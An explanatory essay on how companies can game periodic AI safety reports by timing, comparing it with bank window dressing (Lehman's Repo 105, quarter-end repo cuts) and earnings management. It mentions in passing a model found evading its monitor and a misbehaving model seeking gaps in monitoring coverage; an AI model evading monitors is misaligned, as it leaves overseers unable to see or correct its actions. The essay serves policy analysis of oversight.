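# Gaming and manipulation of periodic AI safety disclosures

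## What periodic AI safety reports are and how a fixed date can be exploited

A periodic AI safety report describes, at set intervals, the dangers a company sees in the AI models it builds and what it is doing about them. Most of these companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. California and New York both define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies send some reports confidentially to a government office and publish others on their websites.

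The case for reporting is that developers know much more than anyone else about what their models can do and how they use them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives three purposes for reporting: to make governments and industry aware of new risks, to push developers towards better safety practices, and to give regulators enough information about the technology to regulate it sensibly. Under its proposal, developers would share details of training and deployment only with governments, but would share test results, incidents and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well.

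All of this assumes that a report describes how the company normally operates. A company that knows the date in advance can arrange for its practices to be better than usual when it reports.

### Three forms of report

A calendar report, or periodic disclosure, is due every three, six or twelve months, whatever has happened in between. A release report is due when a developer puts out a new model, and is usually a system card, a long document that describes test results and safeguards. An incident report is due within a fixed time after something serious goes wrong. Release and incident reports are both event-triggered disclosures.

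The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) uses all three forms. Its calendar element is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models, due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in force from 1 January 2027, copies that structure with a shorter deadline for incidents. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice, which sets out steps for complying with the EU's AI Act, report serious incidents to the European AI Office within 2 to 15 days, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026). Some reporting commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in its safety policy to produce a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's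 *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

The main reason to have calendar reports as well as a release report for each model is to cover internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before a public release or without one. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that reporting tied to releases can miss internal work that contributes to no particular release, such as ongoing AI research. They also think a fixed schedule is simpler to enforce and easier to verify than a duty to report "significant" changes, which leaves the developer to judge what is significant. They propose a report every 90 days or at each significant change, whichever comes sooner.

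This seems right but incomplete. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce because it is predictable, which also makes it easy to prepare for.

### Dates, snapshots and averages

A report describes the organisation as it stood on the coverage date, which is usually some time before publication. New York's current guidance calls for the internal-use summary within 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If a summary submitted on 30 April describes the company as of 31 March, the company can, without breaking any rule, omit a model that went into internal use on 5 April.

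A snapshot figure is a measurement taken on a single date. A period average takes in all or many days of the reporting period.

Window dressing, a term from finance, means temporarily improving a measured quantity around the date it is reported. In 2018 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, complained of "temporary reductions of transaction volumes in key financial markets around reference dates" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, *Basel Proposes New Leverage Ratio Disclosure Requirements*, 2018). These reductions made banks look less indebted than they usually were. The Basel Committee (2024) has since called the practice unacceptable and proposed using yearly averages instead of most year-end values when it assesses the largest banks.

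The word "temporarily" in the definition excludes lasting changes. A developer that extends its monitoring in the week before a report and keeps it extended has responded to a deadline, and prompting such changes is part of a deadline's purpose. A gap between the reporting date and the average doesn't prove bad intent either. Credit analysts quoted in Retail Banker International's *big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* noted that natural seasonality may affect a year-end balance sheet. Activity at AI companies presumably also varies during the year.

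### A 90-day example

Suppose a developer uses its own models heavily for research and engineering, and runs a system that monitors their activity. The system covers 60% of this internal activity for the first 80 days of a 90-day quarter and 99% for the last 10 days. The day after the quarter ends, coverage drops back to 60%.

The case is invented but plausible. Neither state's statute requires developers to report such a figure, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI-development activity and have AI analyse them for problems. A percentage is the obvious way to report progress on such a plan.

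If the models do the same amount of work every day, the quarter yields these figures:

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot on day 90 | coverage on the last day | 99% |
| Average over the quarter | (80 × 60 + 10 × 99) ÷ 90 | 64.3% |
| Lowest day | smallest daily value | 60% |

The snapshot shows that the developer can reach 99% and did so on one day, but it carries no information about the other 89 days. If the models perform 1,000 tasks a day, a reader who applied the snapshot to the whole quarter would conclude that about 900 tasks escaped monitoring, when the true number is 32,100.

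The average shows that a little over a third of the quarter's activity went unmonitored. It doesn't show how coverage varied from day to day, since a developer with a steady 64.3% every day would report the same number. The lowest day shows how weak the protection became, which matters most where one bad day is enough to cause harm, for instance if an employee or a misbehaving model is looking for a gap. But one afternoon's outage could bring that figure close to zero in an otherwise excellent quarter.

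A quarterly average is also harder to inflate than a snapshot, which requires high coverage on only one day. If the developer keeps coverage at 99% for *k* days of a 90-day quarter and at 60% for the rest, the average is 60 + 39 × *k*/90, so each extra day at 99% adds about 0.43 percentage points. Raising the average to 80% takes 47 days at 99%, and raising it to 95% takes 81, by which time the developer is more or less doing what it reports.

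The length of the averaging window also matters. Charnock and colleagues suggest using a mean over the month before publication, though for a different quantity, the share of internal computing that goes to internally deployed models. In the monitoring example, a 30-day mean published on the last day of the quarter would be 73%. This is much closer than 99% to the figure for the whole quarter, but still almost nine points too high. If the developer published 30 days after the quarter ended, the mean would cover the following month instead.

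Real gaps of this type are usually smaller. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, compared banks' quarter-end leverage ratios (roughly, capital as a share of total exposures) with their averages over the quarter. It found several differences of around 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points and one of 0.9, which are still large relative to the required minimum of 3%.

### Five ways to manipulate a periodic report

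The developer in the example changed its real activity around the date. Accountants call this "real activity manipulation" when a company does it to move its earnings, for instance by cutting research spending late in the year. The developer could also reach the same number by pausing most of the work it does not monitor, instead of monitoring more. If it monitors 600 of 1,000 daily tasks, suspending 394 of the other 400 for ten days also gives 99%, without improving the monitoring system.

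A company can also leave its operations unchanged and shift what it reports from one period to another. In company accounts, this is called accrual manipulation. For example, if staff find on 28 March that a model has been evading its monitor, the company can keep the case "under investigation" until 2 April and report it in the second quarter's summary instead of the first's. A case like this may also be reportable as an incident, with a separate deadline, but many findings will be too minor for that.

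The company may also be able to choose the date. It could set the coverage date just before a more capable model enters internal use, or ask for a longer interval when it expects a bad quarter. California lets the developer specify any reasonable alternative schedule, while New York's office has to agree to one. In one documented case, an AI developer changed its interval, although this does not look like manipulation. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of safety policy changes that in 2024 it finished a round of model evaluations three days after its own three-month limit, and that it then extended the limit to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability). The reason is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed both the lapse and the change. Still, Anthropic set its own new limit after missing the old one, and outsiders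 had to take its explanation largely on trust.

A subtler method is to choose the measurement. The company keeps the date and the definition but selects the test, the sample or the amount of effort. In safety testing, less effort often produces a more reassuring result, because a model that testers have not pushed hard will look less capable and so less dangerous. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, where testers take the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of seriously underestimating the model to be low. Nothing suggests that the omission was intentional, but outsiders cannot distinguish an oversight from a choice. A company also chooses its measurement when it reports a snapshot despite having daily figures.

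Finally, the company can change the definition. Suppose it decides that short automated jobs no longer count as "internal AI activity", and that 300 of the 400 unmonitored tasks were short automated jobs. Coverage rises from 60% to 86% (600 out of 700). The company may have a good reason for the new definition, but to keep the series comparable it has to restate earlier quarters, which means recalculating them on the new basis. Otherwise, readers see a 26-point improvement even though monitoring has not changed.

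Some of these methods are easier to detect than others. Someone who compares the report with the company's records has a fair chance of noticing a finding in the wrong quarter or a missing category. But if the company changed its real activity for the reporting date, the report and the records agree, because coverage on 31 March really was 99%. Only the records for other days would reveal the change.

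### Lawful timing, misleading presentation and false statement

Not everything above is cheating. The developer in the example could describe its quarter in at least three ways.

Consider a company that monitored 60% of its internal AI activity until 21 March and 99% on 31 March. It could report both figures with their dates. This is lawful timing with full disclosure, and readers have enough information to ask about the sudden rise. It could instead write "we monitor 99% of our internal AI activity" under a heading that names the whole quarter. That was true on 31 March, but it is misleading because most readers would think it applied to the whole quarter. Or it could write that coverage averaged 99% over the quarter, which is false.

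The California and New York laws forbid "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or its management. Both exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The invented average would very likely break these laws if it was material. It is less clear whether the undated "we monitor 99%" would, because neither statute defines "misleading" and the company would presumably argue that it had reported its latest figure in good faith. That defence would look much weaker if internal messages showed that staff planned for coverage to drop again on 1 April.

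Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may struggle to verify these reports and that a developer could understate its risks. They still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the reports form a written record that regulators can use if safety claims later turn out to be incomplete, inaccurate or misleading. This argument is fairly convincing for outright falsehoods but less so for manipulated timing, because nothing released later will contradict a snapshot that was accurate on its date unless the daily figures are released too.

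### When manipulation pays

Whether any of this is worth a company's trouble depends on four conditions.

This only works if the company knows the date in advance. New York's guidance ties the filing to the end of the calendar quarter, so companies know the dates years ahead. If a regulator picked one of the 90 days at random afterwards, the developer in the example would have a one-in-nine chance of being measured on a 99% day, and its expected snapshot would equal the true average of 64.3%.

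The change has to be easy to make and reverse, such as pausing a batch of automated jobs for ten days, or running extra monitoring for a short time if it mainly takes computing power. Retraining a model or rebuilding the company's security takes far more work, and a developer that has done either has little reason to undo it on 1 April. Periodic figures about settings and workloads are therefore easier to manipulate than figures about things that take months to build.

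A company can exploit a fixed reporting date only if readers cannot see data from the other days. California and New York both exempt the internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, so the public cannot see them, and the state office receives only a summary, not the underlying logs. An outside auditor with access to those logs could see the other days. Illinois will require independent compliance audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), though whether auditors look at daily data will depend on what they have to check.

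A fixed date is also only worth exploiting if something depends on the reported figure. AI reporting currently differs most from banking in this respect. A bank's ratio can put it below a legal minimum, but neither state's law sets a minimum share of activity that a developer must monitor, so the 99% on its own gains the company nothing from the regulator. The figure could still matter legally because of the company's own commitments. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and manage severe risks, and Kodama and Chen note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own. A company whose framework promised 95% coverage would then have a legal reason to care which day it measured, and a reason to promise something vaguer next time.

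## Banks that shrink their balance sheets at the end of the quarter

Lenders, rating agencies and regulators judge a bank partly by how much it has borrowed relative to its own capital. A bank can change this ratio within days, so it has a strong reason to care which day a report describes. Depending on their country's rules, banks have reported the ratio either for the last day of the quarter or as an average over the quarter. Researchers can therefore check whether the reporting rule affects what banks do.

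### Repos and leverage

Much of this borrowing takes the form of repurchase agreements, or repos. One firm sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back at a slightly higher price, often the next day, so the deal works like a short secured loan. *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) gives the example of a dealer that borrows $10 million overnight from a money market fund at a yearly rate of 2%. The dealer hands over about $10.1 million of US Treasury notes and buys them back the next day for $10,000,556, of which $556 is interest. The notes are worth about 1% more than the loan, and this margin, called the "haircut", protects the fund if the dealer doesn't pay.

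A repo normally makes the borrower's balance sheet bigger. The securities stay on it because the borrower has to buy them back. The cash is an extra asset and the duty to repay it is an equal extra debt, so the owners' stake (equity) stays the same.

Bank regulators measure leverage by dividing capital by total exposures, so a higher ratio looks safer. Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, instead divided assets by equity, so a lower number looked safer. It preferred net leverage, a version that leaves out some assets, mainly loans Lehman had made against collateral.

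### How Lehman's "Repo 105" worked

From the middle of 2007, the market pressed investment banks to reduce their leverage. The obvious way was to sell assets, but Lehman could sell many of its property and loan holdings only at a loss, and low sale prices would have cast doubt on the value of whatever it kept. So it made much heavier use of a device it had introduced in about 2001, known internally as Repo 105. The court-appointed examiner in the bankruptcy, Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, reconstructed the steps:

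1. Shortly before the quarter ended, Lehman handed over securities for cash and agreed to take them back, usually after seven to ten days. It gave at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, or $108 if it used shares. An ordinary repo with very safe collateral needed about $102.
2. Lehman treated the larger haircut as grounds for recording the deal as a sale under a US accounting standard, SFAS 140. The securities left its balance sheet and the cash replaced them, but no debt appeared.
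3. It used the cash to repay other short-term debts, such as ordinary repos.
4. A few days into the new quarter it borrowed again, returned the cash with interest and put the securities back on its balance sheet.

Leverage falls only at the third step. Valukas illustrates this with a simplified balance sheet and $50 billion of Repo 105 deals:

| $ billion | Before | After the "sale" | After repaying debt |
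|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 7.5 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| Securities | 350 | 300 | 300 |
| Other assets | 442.5 | 442.5 | 442.5 |
| Total assets | 800 | 800 | 750 |
| Liabilities | 773 | 773 | 723 |
| Equity | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Net leverage | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.8 |

(Net leverage here leaves out $350 billion of secured lending, which is part of "other assets".)

Lehman still had to repay the $50 billion, but the final column does not show this. It also still had the assets that worried investors. It tried to put harder-to-sell holdings into Repo 105 but could not find counterparties willing to take them.

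Lehman could not find a US law firm that would confirm that its Repo 105 deals were true sales under US law, so it relied on an opinion under English law from Linklaters, a London firm. When Lehman's American units wanted to use Repo 105, they first transferred their securities to its London subsidiary.

### The amounts by quarter

Valukas calculated what Lehman's net leverage would have been if it had used ordinary repos instead:

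| Quarter ending | Repo 105 ($ billion) | Reported net leverage | With ordinary repos |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | 24.5 | 14.5 | 15.8 |
| February 2007 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 16.8 |
| May 2007 | 31.9 | 15.4 | 16.9 |
| August 2007 | 36.4 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| November 2007 | 38.6 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | 49.1 | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 13.9 |

In an audit document, Lehman's accountants, Ernst & Young, treated anything that moved net leverage by 0.1 as material. Repo 105 moved it by 1.7 to 1.9 in each of the last three quarters.

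Most of the improvement that Lehman reported between November 2007 and May 2008 remains after correcting for Repo 105. Reported net leverage fell by 4.0 points, and the corrected figure fell by 3.9. Repo 105 mainly made the level of leverage look lower in every quarter, and Lehman needed more of it each time to maintain the effect.

Lehman's internal daily figures show that its use of Repo 105 fell after one quarter ended and rose again before the next one did. It was $49.1 billion on 29 February 2008, $12.8 billion on 14 March and $24.7 billion at the end of April. It was $25.3 billion on 13 May, then rose to $39.2 billion on 27 May and $50.4 billion on 30 May, the last trading day of the quarter.

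So about half of the May total was window dressing in the strict sense, while the other half was also there mid-quarter. Lehman had about $27 billion of tangible equity, so each half lowered net leverage by roughly 0.9 points. Reporting a daily average would have removed most of the first effect but almost none of the second, because Lehman was recording loans as sales on ordinary days as well.

### Motive and disclosure

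Some former employees told Valukas that Repo 105 also had a financing purpose. Lehman did receive cash, but it could have raised the same amount more cheaply through ordinary repos, with the same securities and mostly the same counterparties. One senior manager, who thought the extra cost negligible, had written "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it" to a colleague the day before a quarter ended.

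One of Lehman's internal rules required the amount of Repo 105 outstanding during a month to stay at around 80% of the month-end figure, and another capped the month-end figure at 120% of the daily average. A former financial controller said the rules were meant to ensure that the deals had a legitimate business purpose. Valukas thought this made little sense, since a firm with a good business reason for the deals would not need to limit how much they rose at month-end. He concluded that the rules were meant to keep the practice "under the radar". Lehman broke both rules at every quarter-end from mid-2006 onwards. Its staff were tracking the same comparison between period-end and average use that would have exposed the practice to outsiders.

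Lehman stated in its published accounts that it treated repos as financing, and its board, the rating agencies and its regulators told Valukas that they had not known about Repo 105. Valukas did not decide whether the accounting complied with SFAS 140, because an item can comply with an accounting standard and still leave the accounts as a whole misleading. He concluded that there were "colorable claims", meaning claims with enough support to bring to court, against four senior executives and Ernst & Young, but he did not find that any of them was liable.

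### Banks that report a snapshot and banks that report an average

Lehman is a single, extreme case. Munyan studied a simpler and more common practice, in which dealers cut their repo borrowing just before the quarter ends, sell the securities and buy them back soon afterwards. Unlike Lehman, these dealers do not seem to have agreed in advance to buy the securities back, so the sales are real.

The data are confidential daily records from the US tri-party repo market, where a custodian bank handles the deal between borrower and lender. They cover about $1.7 trillion of repos a day from July 2008 to July 2014. During this period, US banks reported quarterly averages as well as quarter-end figures, while foreign banks reported only quarter-end figures. Foreign banks therefore had much more to gain from shrinking their balance sheets at the end of the quarter.

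| Home of the dealer's parent bank | Typical repo borrowing | Change on last day of quarter | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | $856 billion | −$151 billion | −18% |
| Japan | $43 billion | −$9 billion | −20% |
| United States | $725 billion | −$11 billion | −2% |

The figure for US dealers is statistically indistinguishable from zero. European dealers borrowed less than usual at the end of all 24 quarters, while US dealers borrowed more than usual in 13 and less in 11. European borrowing was already $48 billion below normal on the fifth-to-last trading day of the quarter, and it was still $62 billion below normal on the first day of the next.

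Munyan tested the main alternative explanations. European borrowing did not fall at month-ends that were not also quarter-ends, which suggests that the quarter-end drop was not caused by month-end payments, such as payrolls, draining cash from the market.

The fall in borrowing at quarter-end seems to have come from the dealers rather than their lenders. Money market funds are major lenders in this market, and at quarter-ends they were left with nearly $20 billion that they could not invest, which suggests that they wanted to lend more than dealers wanted to borrow. Borrowing costs should have risen if cash had become scarce, but they did not. Munyan also found a difference that is hard to explain by anything on the lender's side. When he compared loans from the same lender to different dealers, European dealers' borrowing dropped by 13.6% at quarter-end, while American and Japanese dealers'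 borrowing did not change significantly.

European banks with more debt also cut their borrowing more. For each percentage point lower a bank's capital ratio was, its dealer borrowed about $755 million less on the last day of the quarter. US banks showed no such pattern.

If European and American dealers would otherwise have behaved alike at quarter-ends, the gap of about 16 percentage points between them is the effect of reporting only a snapshot. The tests above make this assumption fairly plausible, but they don't prove it. Banks weren't assigned to reporting rules at random, and European and American banks also differ in their other regulations and their business. Munyan thinks the reporting difference is probably the main cause, but accepts that other institutional differences may contribute.

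The leverage ratio introduced after the financial crisis kept the difference in reporting rules between countries. According to the New York Fed's *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter-End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (2017), banks from the euro area, Switzerland and Japan report this ratio as a snapshot on the last day of the quarter, while American and British banks use daily averages for most of its components. A later journal article, *How Has Monetary and Regulatory Policy Affected Trading Relationships*, argues that the new rules gave foreign dealers a further incentive to window-dress but did not affect American dealers. Aldasoro and colleagues (2022) also used this difference and found, according to *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-ends significantly more than banks elsewhere.

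Averaging doesn't remove every reason to adjust at quarter-end, though. The Federal Reserve (2025) found that both foreign and American dealers increased their repo lending through a central clearing house at quarter-ends from early 2023 to late 2024. They probably did this because a bank can offset loans and borrowings that go through the same clearing house, and so report a smaller balance sheet. American dealers may care about other quarter-end figures, such as those in their published accounts, but that is a guess.

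### Shrinking at year-end to look less important

The largest banks have a second figure to manage, a yearly score based on year-end data. Since the financial crisis, "global systemically important banks" (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the whole financial system, have had to hold extra capital. The Basel Committee sets the amount from this score, which combines 13 indicators, including size, lending to other financial firms and derivatives. A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the total for a large sample of global banks. The overall score is a weighted average of these shares in basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

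The score matters most near the thresholds where capital requirements rise. A bank with 130 to 229 points must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are). At 230 points, this rises to 1.5%. A bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €2.5 billion in capital if its score rose from 229 to 230.

A bank near a threshold can lower its score by shrinking its positions before the year-end. Over-the-counter derivatives, which firms trade directly with one another instead of on an exchange, have a weight of 6.67% in the score. The indicator uses their notional amount, the face value on which the contracts' payments are based, which is much larger than the sum at risk. A bank with 5% of the total notional amount gets about 33 points from this indicator. If it cuts its notional amount by a fifth for the year-end and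 other banks' amounts stay the same, it loses about 6 points.

Naylor and colleagues, who work at the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and the ECB, tested whether banks do this. They used quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks, which together held 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. For each bank, they compared the fourth quarter with the quarters on either side. They then compared banks that expected to be close to a threshold with banks that didn't, before and after the extra capital requirement began to take effect in 2016. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that affects all banks every December, such as the holidays.

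Before 2016, banks near a threshold and other banks behaved in broadly similar ways. Afterwards, the banks near a threshold shrank their derivatives at year-end significantly more than the others. Naylor and colleagues estimate that the scoring system caused a year-end fall of about €30 trillion in notional amounts, which is 5% of the global total and around half of the whole year-end dip. They also found a link for repos, but it was statistically weaker and they are cautious about it.

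The differences between banks fit the explanation well. The sharpest falls came from banks that expected to land just below a threshold and so had the most to lose from a slightly higher score. Banks just above a threshold shrank less, perhaps because supervisors can use their judgment to move a bank back up if it dips below. Some banks also face a stricter national requirement, so the global score doesn't affect how much capital they hold. These banks seemed to shrink less on average.

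In Munyan's data, American banks' repo borrowing barely moved at quarter-ends, when they had to report averages. But their derivatives have fallen sharply at year-ends since 2016, a period in which the score has used a single date. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two findings concern different markets and partly different years, but it counts against the idea that American banks are simply less inclined to window-dress.

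Other studies covered fewer banks but measured the consequences or used more detailed data. Naylor and colleagues report that Garcia and colleagues (2023) recalculated European banks' scores from the neighbouring quarters. The Garcia team estimated that year-end dips gave up to 13 banks a lower capital requirement between 2014 and 2020, and that three of these escaped G-SIB status altogether. Bassi and colleagues (2023), at the ECB, used daily records of individual repo deals. They found that in the last four days of the year, G-SIBs close to a threshold cut the repos that count towards the score and kept up those that do not. A seasonal lull seems unlikely to explain this, but the comparison involved only six banks, three near a threshold and three further away.

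### The proposal to average the scores

The Basel Committee published its consultation, *Global systemically important banks* (2024), on the same day in March 2024 as the study by Naylor and colleagues. The yearly averages the Committee proposed would apply to the "stock" indicators, which measure an amount outstanding at one time. Some other indicators already use totals for the whole year.

The Basel Committee considered averages of quarter-end, month-end and daily values, and favoured daily ones. The choice makes a big difference. Bassi and colleagues found that EU banks' repo volumes fall by about 12.5% at ordinary quarter-ends and 25% at year-end. Suppose that a bank's repos follow this pattern and that each dip lasts four trading days. The reported figure would then fall short of the bank's normal level by these amounts:

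| Reporting basis | Calculation | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | one dip of 25% | 25% |
| Average of 4 quarter-ends | (3 × 12.5 + 25) ÷ 4 | 15.6% |
| Average of 12 month-ends | (3 × 12.5 + 25) ÷ 12 | 5.2% |
| Average of 250 trading days | 4 × (3 × 12.5 + 25) ÷ 250 | 1.0% |

Quarter-end averaging would therefore leave much of the problem in place. Month-end averaging looks better in a calculation that assumes banks would not start shrinking their balance sheets at the other eight month-ends. Banks have little reason to do that now, but a month-end average would give them a reason.

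The Committee also wanted the rule to cover every bank in the exercise, not only those with a history of year-end dips. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024), one reason was that banks are scored relative to each other. When one bank shrinks its balance sheet at year-end, the other banks' shares of the total rise, so banks that don't window-dress look more systemically important than they are.

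Three financial trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied jointly that they did not think the proposal rested on "robust evidence" of window dressing. They have a point about repos, where even Naylor and colleagues hesitate to draw firm conclusions. A bank may also shrink at the end of December without deciding to, because trading slows over the holidays and corporate customers may repay loans to tidy up their own accounts. Even deliberate cuts may have other aims, since bank levies, stress tests and contributions to the EU's fund for failing banks also use year-end figures.

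These explanations probably account for part of the half of the derivatives dip that Naylor and colleagues do not attribute to the scores, but they explain the other half much less well. A quiet December affects banks near a threshold and banks far from one, and it would not have started to affect the two groups differently just as the capital requirement came in.

Cost seems to be the better objection. Naylor and colleagues accept that more demanding reporting rules would add to banks' workload. The Committee acknowledged that banks might struggle to produce frequent figures for certain indicators, and offered to consider exceptions where banks could show this. One of the 13 indicators is "Level 3" assets, which have no observable market price, and valuing them every day would presumably be expensive. The objection is weaker for repos, because many large banks should already have the data.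 In 2019 the Committee revised its leverage ratio disclosure rules to include daily averages of repos and similar deals alongside quarter-end values.

The consultation has closed, but it is unclear whether the Basel Committee will adopt averaging, or from what date. The scores in its 2025 assessment, published that November, still used data from the end of the 2024 financial year, so a bank could have lowered its score by shrinking for the last few days of that year.

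## Quarterly earnings and the dispute over how often companies should report

Averaging works for banks because a balance sheet shows a single moment. Profit is already a total for the whole quarter, but companies can still manipulate it because they have to decide which quarter each sale and cost belongs to. Accountants call this earnings management, a term that covers lawful choices as well as fraud.

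The pressure comes mainly from targets. Stock analysts publish forecasts of each quarter's profit, and a company's share price can drop sharply if the company misses the forecast by a cent or two per share. Managers also want to avoid reporting even a small loss and to beat the profit from the same quarter a year earlier.

### Two ways to move profit

Suppose analysts expect a company to make a profit of $21 million in each of the first two quarters. The company is on track to make $19 million in the first, which is $2 million short, and $23 million in the second.

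A company could use accrual manipulation, which changes only the accounts. If customers owe it $100 million on 31 March, it has to estimate how much they will never pay and record that amount as a cost straight away. Its honest estimate is 5%, or $5 million. If it assumes 3% instead, the cost falls to $3 million and profit rises from $19 million to $21 million. But the customers still don't pay the other $2 million, so the company has to record that cost in the second quarter.

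Or it could use real activity manipulation by postponing $2 million of machine maintenance from March to April. This also raises first-quarter profit to $21 million. But a neglected machine breaks down, and the late maintenance and the repair together cost $2.5 million.

| Profit, $ million | First quarter | Second quarter | Half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 19 | 23 | 42 |
| Lower estimate of unpaid bills | 21 | 21 | 42 |
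| Postponed maintenance | 21 | 20.5 | 41.5 |

The accounting trick leaves the half-year total unchanged, while postponing the maintenance costs the company half a million dollars. The delay is still safer for the managers, because an auditor can challenge a 3% estimate but not the date when a company services its machines.

A less obvious form of real manipulation is making more goods than the company sells. Say a factory has fixed costs of $10 million a quarter and sells 100,000 units. If it makes exactly 100,000, each unit carries $100 of fixed cost and the whole $10 million counts against profit. If it makes 125,000, each carries only $80, so the units sold account for $8 million and the other $2 million stays on the balance sheet as part of the value of unsold stock. Profit is $2 million higher, although the company has sold no more units and has spent extra cash on goods it may not need.

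(Companies can also choose when to announce a bad figure, for instance when few people are watching, but this doesn't change the figure itself.)

### The shortage of small losses

If companies nudge small losses into small profits, they should report fewer small losses and more small profits than expected. David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev (1997), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, looked for this pattern in the annual profits of US companies from 1976 to 1994. They divided each company's profit by its market value at the start of the year, sorted the results into narrow bands, and compared the number of companies in each band with the average of the two adjacent bands. The distribution was fairly smooth except around zero, where small losses were unusually rare and small profits unusually common.

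They estimated from the size of the gap that 30% to 44% of companies that would otherwise have had a small loss had managed to report a profit. They found a similar but weaker pattern in year-to-year changes in earnings, where an estimated 8% to 12% of companies facing a small decrease had turned it into an increase.

This is indirect evidence, since Burgstahler and Dichev did not observe anyone manipulating earnings. In *Earnings Management?* (2005), Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued that the method could produce the gap by itself, because it divides earnings by share price. Companies that lose one cent per share tend to have much lower share prices than companies that earn one cent. If the prices are $2 and $10, the loss becomes −0.5% and the profit becomes +0.1%, so the small loss ends up further from zero than the small profit. Durtschi and Easton also objected to how researchers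 select companies for these samples. William Beaver, Maureen McNichols and Karen Nelson (2007) added tax as another explanation, because it pulls profits down towards zero but does not affect losses in the same way.

In 2015, Burgstahler and Elizabeth Chuk defended the original result, arguing that scaling and sample selection do not explain the gap. The same year, Thomas Gilliam, Frank Heflin and Jeffrey Paterson reported that the gap had disappeared after 2002, when the US tightened its accounting laws. This counts against the critics' explanation, because a gap that came purely from dividing by share price should have survived a change in the law. Manipulation probably explains some of the missing losses, but the estimate of 30% to 44% depends too heavily on the method to take literally.

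### What executives say they would do

For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 US financial executives and interviewed 20 more. They asked what the executives' companies might do, within accounting rules, if they were likely to miss a profit target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said their company would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% said it would delay a new project, even at a small cost to the company's value. Only 28% said it would draw on reserves set aside earlier, and 8% said it would change an accounting assumption.

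The survey also found that 78% of respondents would give up some long-term value for smoother profits, though most of these would give up only a little.

These answers describe hypothetical choices and probably understate accounting manipulation. The survey took place soon after two large US companies, Enron and WorldCom, were found to have falsified their accounts, and executives can admit to trimming the advertising budget much more comfortably than to adjusting the books. The 80% figure is more credible, since few people would falsely claim to be willing to harm their own company.

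### From the accounts to the business

In *Earnings Management Through Real Activities Manipulation* (2006), Sugata Roychowdhury looked for signs of such behaviour in US companies' accounts from 1987 to 2001. He estimated what each company's cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending (research, advertising and overheads) would normally be, given its sales, industry and year. He then examined about 500 cases in which a company reported a profit of less than 0.5% of its assets, because these companies were the most likely to have avoided a loss this way.

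Compared with other companies, their production costs were higher than normal by about 5% of assets, which suggests overproduction. Their discretionary spending was lower by about 6% of assets. Their cash flow was lower by about 2%, as one would expect if they were giving discounts or easy credit to bring sales forward.

A struggling company may spend less on research simply because it is struggling, which weakens the evidence. Roychowdhury also chose his suspects from companies with earnings just above zero, so some of the doubts about whether that group contains many manipulators also apply to his study. But the three traces together are more convincing than the gap alone, because dividing earnings by share price would not explain why these companies made too many goods.

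In 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, the US passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made chief executives personally certify their company's accounts and required stronger internal controls. This made manipulating accruals riskier, but the act did nothing comparable to stop companies from cutting research spending near the end of a quarter to raise reported earnings.

In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared accrual and real earnings manipulation before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, using about 87,000 company-years of data from 1987 to 2005. Accrual manipulation rose until 2002 and then fell significantly. Real manipulation had been declining before the law and rose significantly afterwards. Companies that just reached a profit target showed the same switch.

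The law applied across the market at about the same time, so this study has no good comparison group, and the scandals alone could have frightened managers away from accounting tricks. Whether because of the law or the scandals, managers seem to have switched to a method that was safer for them once accounting tricks became dangerous. Total manipulation may still have fallen, because the study does not show that the new kind replaced the old dollar for dollar. But the new kind does more damage to the business and leaves less for an auditor to find.

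A similar switch could happen in AI safety reporting. If a regulator only checked developers' reports against their records, developers might misdate fewer findings and make more temporary changes to their operations.

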